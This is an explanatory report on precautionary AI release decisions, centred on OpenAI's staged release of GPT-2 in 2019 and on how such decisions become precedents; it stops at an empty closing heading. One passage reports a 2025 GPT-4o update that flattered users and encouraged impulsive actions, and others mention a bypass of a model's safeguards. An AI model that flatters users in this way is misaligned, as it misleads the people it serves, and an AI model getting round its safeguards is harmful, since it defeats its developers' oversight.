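# How one precautionary release decision shapes the norms for later AI models

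## What a precautionary release decision is

A precautionary release decision is a company's choice to hold back a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to release it with extra restrictions, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. The latest examples include Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which their developers held back in 2026.

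When a developer holds a model back and nothing bad follows, the caution may have been needless, in which case the next model can go out sooner. The caution may also have worked, or the fear may have been sound but early, with the dangerous model still a generation or two away. The developer and everyone else should treat the next model differently depending on which explanation is right, but the absence of harm is consistent with all three.

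### Models, weights and the range of release choices

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Developers train it on a vast number of examples instead of writing out its rules. The training procedure adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are just data, so anyone who obtains a copy and has enough computing power can run the model without paying that cost again.

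The main choice in a release decision is therefore whether to give outsiders the weights or only let them use a model that stays on the developer's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. Five options are enough for thinking about precaution. One of them, release to selected partners, became prominent in 2026. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists several models that developers released only to chosen organisations under "trusted-access" programmes.

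| Release choice | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing, though the developer's own staff may use the model | Google's Flamingo | Yes, by releasing later |
| Selected partners | A vetted group may use the model | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber | Yes, by ending access |
| API access (API: application programming interface) | Outside programmers send requests to the model from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Yes, by ending access |
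| Public product | Members of the public use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes, by withdrawing the product |
| Published weights | Anyone can download, alter and run the model | DeepSeek R1 | No |

A developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also remove its safety measures and share the modified model. Websites that host model files can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove the copies people have already saved.

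Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the release of model weights "one-directional". A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. This is a strong argument for starting closed, but taken alone it would favour withholding every model indefinitely, including harmless ones. Published weights let outside researchers study a model's inner workings, let people with sensitive data run it on their own machines, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt it. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. The argument for starting closed is strongest when a serious danger is plausible and testing has not settled whether it is real.

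Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. Ending access does not take back the text, code or information about software flaws that users have already obtained. Hosting also offers no protection once the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

A company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, including research on a more capable successor. For this reason, *Beware delaying public deployment* disputes the assumption that safety efforts should focus on the moment of public release.

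### What counts as precautionary

In this report, a release decision is precautionary if the developer delays, restricts or adds safeguards to the release before anyone has established that the model is dangerous. A developer may know that a model can find flaws in software without knowing whether its release would lead to harm, since attackers may already have equally good tools and defenders may patch quickly. In other cases, tests do not establish even what the model can do. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

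The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, and developers face a version of it too. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

Many delays have causes other than caution, so a late release doesn't by itself show that a company was being cautious. In February 2025 OpenAI limited its GPT-4.5 model to subscribers paying $200 a month because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, the company had run short of the specialised chips that run its models (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, 2025). GovAI examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found 68 instances in which a model reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or never. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all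 data protection law, and nine to causes such as computing capacity, language support and unfinished products. Because GovAI compared regions, it would have missed any model that a company held back everywhere.

A response to harm already seen is different again. On 25 April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later, after observing this behaviour in the released product.

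A developer under a legal ban no longer has a choice about release. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The government may well have acted from precaution, since it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disagreed with the order and obeyed because it had to. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

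Some cases are borderline. Pease and Lundy, in *OpenAI Limits Next-Gen Model Release*, describe how OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted customers after the White House asked it to. A company is not entirely free to refuse such a request, because the government can also issue bans.

A company can also have more than one motive for the same decision. When OpenAI slowed its work on new models in August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave safety as the reason. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate, and added in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. Losing researchers is presumably also a commercial problem for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can rarely tell whether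 a company would have slowed down without the safety concern. It is sensible to count a mixed decision as precautionary where there is evidence of a real safety concern, but to be more careful about what one infers from it.

### Delay, restricted access and added safeguards

Precaution takes three forms, and developers often combine them.

Delaying a release keeps the model from all outsiders for a time. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model for the second time. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks and a review of high-risk areas. The checks had to come before the release because nobody could have recalled the weights afterwards. A delay achieves little unless someone uses the time, and it withholds the model's benefits from careful and careless users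 alike.

Restricted access lets some people use the model while others wait. When a model is good at finding software flaws, the usual aim is to give defenders a head start over attackers. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes the choice as an economic problem. A longer period of restricted access gives defenders more time to prepare while attackers are shut out, but it also makes everyone else who would benefit from the model wait. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it at once, depending on that balance and on who must pay for any harm. Gans finds that the justified period of restriction is shorter when general availability is more valuable.

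Staged release combines restriction with delay. The developer widens access in steps, by model size or by group of users, and looks for signs of harm before each new step. Solaiman found no standard interval between steps, and noted that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

A developer can release a model with added safeguards to limit misuse, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, which it built on the more powerful Mythos, adding safeguards to keep users away from Mythos's hacking abilities. The safeguards had drawbacks for customers. Anthropic acknowledged complaints that they were too broad, and it began keeping customer data for 30 days to study attempts to get around them.

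This form of precaution works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because people who have the weights can remove safeguards far more easily. A developer with doubts about an open-weight model has to rely mainly on delaying publication of the weights or not publishing them at all.

### Norms, precedents, thresholds and frameworks

A norm is a shared expectation about what developers ought to do, and developers who breach it draw criticism. Many developers publish a "system card", a document describing how they built and tested a model, when they release it. This common practice becomes a norm only once a developer that skips the card has to explain why. Solaiman observed in 2023 that AI had no standards body to define responsible release, and that developers largely determined how release worked. In that situation, what a few leading companies do can easily become what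 everyone is expected to do.

A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide a similar later case the same way. No general rule obliges AI companies to follow one another's decisions, so a precedent in this field serves only as an argument, for example that a company should hold back a model because it resembles one that was held back before. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that decisions about publishing weights rest on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, "not on ideology or precedent". That is a reasonable ideal, but precautionary decisions arise when nobody has yet demonstrated safety or danger, and people then tend to rely on the most similar earlier case.

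A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to move once a profitable model is ready. Developers still need judgement, because tests may not show whether a model has reached the threshold.

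A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the lower threshold, "High", until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

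Such a policy turns a single judgement into a standing rule, but a company can rewrite its own rule. Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, on the ground that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Legislation now covers some of the same issues. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

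### Three questions about later models

A single decision becomes a precedent only if somebody invokes it, and that need not be the company that made it. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote on X that OpenAI's pause in August 2026 could guide the handling of later safety concerns. Governments can also draw their own lessons. After the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's earlier warnings about its models. He wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

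A harmless outcome is a period after the decision in which nobody observed the feared harm. To judge the decision by that outcome, one would need to know what would have happened had the developer chosen otherwise. A developer that gave partners monitored access may at least have records of attempted misuse, but one that kept the model entirely in-house has learned much less about what outsiders would have done with it.

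The verdict on a new model can depend on the reference class, the set of earlier cases with which it is compared. Anthropic objected to the June order partly by arguing that other models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws that the bypass of Fable 5 had exposed. By that comparison, the bypass added little risk. Someone who instead compared Fable 5 with the more powerful Mythos, whose abilities the safeguards were meant to contain, could see the same bypass as an early sign of a larger failure.

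## OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next word in a piece of text and can write whole paragraphs by repeating this step. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, reporting that the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained the model on text from 8 million web pages.

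GPT-2's results were striking for the time but uneven. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) recounts that the model produced a nine-paragraph news story from a two-sentence opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI found that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

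### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it. In the licence, OpenAI allowed anyone to use the small model for any purpose and merely asked them to use it responsibly and label its output.

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 because people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. It gave no example of anyone doing this with GPT-2 and did not estimate how likely such misuse was. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today."

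OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology out of reach permanently, because it knew that other researchers had the skill to rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI was also thinking about later models from the start. It wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In the GPT-2 announcement, it predicted that AI researchers would eventually have to settle when to publish and when not to, a question biologists and computer security specialists had long debated, and it offered its own decision as a case study. The decision is therefore hard to judge on GPT-2's danger alone, since a lab that wants to practise caution may reasonably choose a model that is not very dangerous.

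OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", though summaries of the episode often attribute it to OpenAI. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, put the phrase in quotation marks in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) and attributed it to media coverage of AI research in general. The wording affects how one judges the decision in hindsight. If OpenAI had declared the model dangerous, a year without apparent harm would count heavily against that claim. But OpenAI expressed concern about the model and uncertainty about its decision, which later events can hardly refute.

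### The case for release and the case for withholding

According to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, a look back at 2019 by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, many machine learning researchers suspected that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 for publicity, and they feared for their field's habit of openness. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially risky.

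Some critics shared the worry about misuse. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had told The Verge that the technology could fill the web with plausible prose and "drown out all other speech". A day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he nonetheless set out a case for releasing the model, because he thought that side had so far received little thoughtful input. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it.

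Zhang gave the fullest argument for release. He divided technologies open to misuse into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to the most destructive ones, since knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Today everyone knows about Photoshop, and a doctored picture rarely does lasting damage. On this view, OpenAI should have made GPT-2's abilities as widely known as possible, and publishing the model was the best way to do that.

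Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was much of a threat. The unicorn story contradicted itself by giving its unicorns four horns, and he thought none of the samples were good enough for direct misuse. Withholding the model also prevented other researchers from building on it or checking OpenAI's results. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one of them.

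The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, criticized how OpenAI withheld the model but took no position on whether it should have. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before the announcement, but academics could not examine it, and the published case for danger was a list of bullet points. EFF thought this led to alarming headlines that nobody outside OpenAI could check. It asked for full access for academic researchers and wider consultation before any similar decision.

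OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and EFF rejected the comparison. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program waits to publish it until the maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication, so the waiting period had no natural end.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Campaigners had flooded the US telecoms regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were recognizable because they followed almost the same template. A language model could write thousands of short comments that all differed. The weaknesses Zhang had found would hardly matter in such comments, because two sentences leave little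 room for contradiction.

Zelikman thought that public awareness would do less good for text than it had for photographs, because pictures online mostly support what somebody has written, while text is how people exchange information. If readers could no longer tell which comments came from people, websites might have to verify every user's identity, or readers might listen only to people they already trusted. He considered both outcomes bad. His argument seems stronger than the opposing one when there is a large volume of text, since knowing that some of ten thousand comments are fake doesn't help a reader much in finding them, whereas a viewer who knows that a photograph may be fake can doubt that photograph.

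Zelikman conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain from automated propaganda could build their own version of GPT-2, and he expected a public copy within months anyway. Withholding the model could therefore only keep it from less capable abusers for a limited time. He supported the decision mainly because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond and let researchers use a lower-stakes case to "build up expectations and guidelines for the harder examples."

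Both sides of the debate thought other labs might copy OpenAI. Zhang and EFF feared this. EFF noted that private labs already had commercial reasons to keep their work secret, and that the expectation of openness was one of the few pressures against secrecy. If a respected lab broke with that expectation on safety grounds, it would make secrecy easier for every other lab. Zelikman hoped other labs would copy OpenAI because he wanted them to be in the habit of caution before it was badly needed.

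### How a partial release became a staged one

In February, OpenAI had no published schedule for releasing the larger models and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the announcement, when it published the next size up. Alongside staged release, it shared the two largest models privately with partners working on AI and security.

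| Month in 2019 | Model published | Size as OpenAI first gave it | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training dataset |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Technical report, template agreement for sharing models |
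| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2 text |

In the May update, OpenAI also gave its first detailed reasons for releasing a model. It judged the medium model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something similar. It had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human work this took, how soon others might publish a replication, what uses OpenAI had observed so far, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It gave no weightings or thresholds for these factors, so outsiders could not have used them to predict when the next model would be released.

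In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. By the time it did so, in November, other groups had released larger language models, so the last stage served more to demonstrate staged release than to prevent misuse. OpenAI acknowledged the larger models and explained that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the whole process.

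Calling the plan "original" was also somewhat inaccurate, since it dated from May. OpenAI's account of its past came into dispute again in March 2025, when its former policy lead Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its AI safety history, according to Fortune (2025).

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

The nine months produced some evidence on whether readers believed GPT-2's text, whether software could spot it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

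Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people found GPT-2's articles credible. In one group of participants, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person generated samples and periodically chose some to show participants, to imitate how a disinformation operation might work. The 72% figure therefore reflects a person working with GPT-2, which is probably the more realistic threat, but it is weak evidence about fully automatic propaganda. OpenAI said in August that this result and work on another model, Grover, made it more cautious about releasing language models.

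OpenAI said a second Cornell survey made it more inclined to publish the largest GPT-2 model, because people found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's. The average credibility ratings out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest, so the last increase in size added 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before. Comparing a model with one that is already public is a sensible way to estimate what its release adds, but the result depends on the baseline. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model, and the 774-million model was the baseline only because OpenAI had published it in August.

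Detection proved harder. In August, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s, and less if the language model had been trained further on new material. In November, OpenAI published its own detector, which it built by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web text. The detector caught about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's output.

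OpenAI did not think this accuracy was high enough for the detector to be used alone. If 1 in 100 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of both human and machine posts correctly would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts in a sample of 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people, so about five in six flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be only about ten false flags. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and it recognised that publishing the detector would help people trying to evade it.

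OpenAI's partner the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied deliberate misuse. Its researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2, but not that any had done so.

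OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded copies of GPT-2, so it looked for evidence of misuse online, including on anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 to boost spam and phishing, but no "evidence of writing code, documentation, or instances of misuse." It added that it could not be aware of all threats, and that a determined actor could replicate a language model without any release.

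This is a narrower statement than "nobody misused GPT-2". It also covers the largest model only before its public release, so the search could not have found harm from that release.

Jack Clark, another co-author of the announcement, revisited the decision in 2024, when he was working at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasting AI risks to timing a financial market, because in both, one can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the date right.

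### The replications, and Connor Leahy's change of mind

Withholding the weights could delay misuse only until someone else published an equivalent model. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-sized version. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. It described the process as awkward because companies had to talk candidly about unreleased systems and often did not know whom to contact.

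In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July without waiting for OpenAI. Google had given him free computing time through a programme for researchers, and he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. In a long essay he argued that publishing the model would push people to deal with online misinformation, and he invited readers to change his mind.

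Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for an hour. He learned more about the dangers and about how much OpenAI had debated the decision internally, but he still planned to publish. In a later conversation, Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, persuaded him not to. Less than a week after his first essay, Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep his model private.

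Leahy still did not think GPT-2 was dangerous, and he stood by most of what he had written. He now argued that "This isn't just about GPT2", because somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system and researchers would need accepted safety norms before then. Competition worked against such norms, since careers and market share often depend on being first. He thought researchers who delayed a release to run more tests should be able to count on their colleagues' respect, even if the concern later turned out to be mistaken. If others published the withheld work, cautious researchers would be penalized and would learn not to delay. Leahy wanted postponement for extra evaluation to be "the norm rather than the exception".

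The argument does not depend on GPT-2 being harmful, which is both its strength and an obvious difficulty. People who accept it must defer to safety concerns they think are wrong, so they have no way to tell a sincere concern from a convenient one. Many researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Leahy's conversations with the staff had convinced him that they were acting in good faith, but few outsiders would have such conversations.

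Leahy also gave up less than it first appeared. In an *Addendum* to the essay, he reported that his copy was much worse than the original. The usual measure is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. The best score before GPT-2 was 99. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published.

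Leahy thought this hardly affected his case. Somebody could save computing time by starting from his weights, he believed he knew how to fix the flaws, and publishing would undercut his message. In a comment, he called the decision mostly symbolic, a signal of good-faith cooperation for the day when someone succeeded. He had at first been more inclined to publish after learning of the failure, because the safety objection had largely gone. The episode is decent evidence that an appeal to norms can change someone's decision, but weak evidence that it would do so if the model were valuable.

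In August, two master's students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no experience in language modelling, and inferred that many other people could do the same. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. The computing cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. That would have deterred most casual spammers in 2019, but not a government. By 2024, Willison put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at about $20.

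The two cases show that the arrangement was fragile, because it required every group able to build the model to hold back, and a single publication was enough to end the delay for everyone. Leahy later took a different course. In 2020, after OpenAI described the much larger GPT-3, he helped start EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build such a model themselves. He recalled in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* that it began as a hobby project among bored hackers.

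### Who followed OpenAI's example within the year

OpenAI openly wanted others to copy its approach. In May it introduced staged release and sharing with partners as methods for GPT-2 "and hopefully future releases". In August it predicted that combining the two would be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI, and it published its template agreement so that others could set up similar partnerships. It also joined the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, in a project on publication norms for machine learning.

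Some groups adopted parts of the approach. In May, Hugging Face, a company that makes software for language models, published a conversational demo built on GPT-2, discussed the ethics of release, and withheld the large version of its model. The same month, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model designed to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. They withheld the largest versions. OpenAI reported that both teams had explicitly adopted staged release similar to its own.

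In August, the startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM. It justified the size by noting that this was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". AI21 used the earlier releases as an upper limit, so it did not need to show that a model of that size was safe.

Such a ceiling rises whenever someone publishes a larger model, and OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model that same month. In September, researchers at Salesforce went further and published CTRL, a comparable model with about 1.6 billion parameters, in full. They said that their decision drew on "emerging norms and governance processes". They followed OpenAI in explaining their release decision but did not hold the model back.

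Following OpenAI's example did not always slow others down, either. The Grover team had withheld its largest weights but published its code. Two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, modified that code to build *OpenGPT-2*, their version of the full-sized model that OpenAI was still holding back.

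## How a single decision becomes a precedent

Several developers followed parts of the approach OpenAI took to GPT-2 in 2019. But a developer can make the same choice as an earlier one without treating that choice as a precedent. It may have reached the same conclusion from its own tests, or it may have commercial reasons for keeping a model to itself. Legal scholars have closely studied the difference between following a precedent and making the same choice independently, because courts often have to follow earlier decisions even when they disagree with them.

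### Following a decision because somebody made it

In an influential 1987 article called "Precedent", the legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote that a person who truly argues from precedent gives weight to an earlier decision even while believing it was a mistake. Fallon (2001) quotes the passage in *Stare Decisis and the Constitution* and explains that a court that agrees with an earlier ruling can reach the same result on the merits, so precedent only makes a difference when the court disagrees or would rather not reopen the question.

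Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) uses the example of boiling an egg to distinguish following precedent from learning from experience. Someone who boils an egg for six minutes, likes the result, and boils the next one for six minutes too is learning from experience, because they now believe that six minutes is the right time. A cook who followed precedent would boil the next egg for six minutes even after deciding that five was better.

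A lower court has to follow precedents set by the courts above it, and a court usually follows its own earlier rulings, a practice lawyers call stare decisis. AI developers have no higher court, so the closest parallel is a company that sticks to its own earlier decision. A rival's decision is more like a ruling from another state. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* gives the example of a judge who reads a New Jersey ruling on unfair car-sales contracts, finds it convincing, and later rules the same way in her own state, although the ruling does not bind her. Much of the copying between AI companies probably also comes from persuasion rather than obligation.

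The usual defence of following a precedent, even one you think is wrong, is that people can plan around settled questions and nobody has time to reopen every question whenever it comes up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that many institutions outside the law also argue from precedent, although philosophers disagree about whether such arguments have any rational force. In AI, the best reason to follow precedent seems to be Connor Leahy's, that researchers who delay a release for safety need to know that others will not immediately publish the same thing.

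Leahy's decision to withhold his copy of GPT-2 also comes closest in that episode to precedent in Schauer's sense, because he followed OpenAI while still believing that GPT-2 was harmless. But it is a weak example because his copy worked badly.

Clear examples of people following a precedent they disagree with are rare, even in court. Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* mentions Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented when the US Supreme Court protected access to contraception but accepted that ruling's authority in *Roe v. Wade*. According to Schauer, most empirical studies find that precedent seldom changes the justices' votes, although they cite it constantly in their opinions. There is at least as much reason to doubt that precedent constrains AI companies. Salesforce cited "emerging norms" of responsible release when it published its CTRL model in full in 2019, but it is hard to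 see what those norms stopped it from doing.

### Setting a precedent for later decisions

Schauer also pointed out that a precedent binds people in the future. Waldron's *Stare decisis and the rule of law* quotes him as saying, "Today is not only yesterday's tomorrow; it is also tomorrow's yesterday." People who know that others will cite their decision often become more careful, and may choose an option they would not have chosen for the present case alone.

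OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly with later models in mind. Being cautious with a weak model sacrifices little, but it can also make the next warning less credible.

Waldron tries to develop this idea, which he thinks Schauer did little with. He argues that a judge should base a decision on a general rule that later judges can apply, and that those judges should not lightly undermine it. The GPT-2 decision was a poor precedent by this standard because OpenAI set no thresholds for release, so a later developer could claim to follow its example while doing almost anything.

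Somebody also has to decide which features make two cases alike. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* compares two cases about faulty products. In 1916, a New York court held the carmaker Buick liable for a defective wheel to a customer who had no contract with the company. Some years later, a woman in Scotland fell ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer, and sued the manufacturer. If she had sued in New York, her lawyers would have said that both cases concerned manufacturers who sold harmful products. The manufacturer's lawyers would have said that the Buick ruling applied to dangerous machines, not to drinks like ginger beer.

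The facts alone don't settle whether a later model is comparable to GPT-2. No two cases are identical, so in Schauer's view people decide that cases are alike rather than discover that they are. GPT-2 could be a precedent for models with more than a billion parameters, models that write believable news, or models whose developers are unsure about misuse. The first category would include thousands of harmless models today, while the last could include a tiny model trained on dangerous biology. The startup AI21 Labs treated size as the feature that mattered when it limited its text generator to the size of earlier public releases.

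A court can also decline to follow a precedent by "distinguishing" it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court points to a difference between the cases and makes a narrower ruling, which must still be consistent with the result of the earlier case. A precedent can therefore influence a decision that goes the other way. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights and explains why GPT-2 was different has taken the precedent more seriously than one that withholds a model without considering GPT-2.

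### Imitation under uncertainty

Companies also copy each other when they are unsure what to do and suspect that others know more. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that this can lead sensible people to ignore their own evidence, a result it calls an informational cascade.

Suppose several labs decide one after another whether to withhold similar models. Withholding is equally likely to be right for all of them or wrong for all of them. Each lab runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each lab sees the earlier labs' decisions but not their test results, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

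1. Lab A's test favours withholding, so it withholds.
2. Lab B can work out what A's test showed. If B's own test agrees, it withholds. If B's test disagrees, the two results cancel out and B tosses a coin. Suppose that B withholds.
3. Lab C's test favours release. But C knows that A's test favoured withholding and that B's probably did too. Withholding still has about a 57% chance of being right, so C withholds.
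4. Lab D realises that C would have withheld whatever its test showed, so D learns nothing from C's choice. D is in the same position as C was, and withholds as well. So does every lab after it.

With a 70% accurate test, the labs end up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a single lab that trusts its own test. If eleven labs shared their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. This is one reason to want developers to publish their test results along with their release decisions.

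Lab C acts against its own test only because it is trying to get the right answer, and it would change its mind if it learned that A's test had been faulty. This resembles following precedent, but a precedent should survive the discovery that the first decision was mistaken, at least for a while. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile because everyone is relying on a small amount of early evidence, so a little new information can reverse the whole group's behaviour.

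The example is much simpler than reality, where models differ and labs talk to each other. OpenAI had also said publicly that it was unsure about GPT-2, so other labs had little reason to infer that it had strong hidden evidence of danger.

### How norms spread

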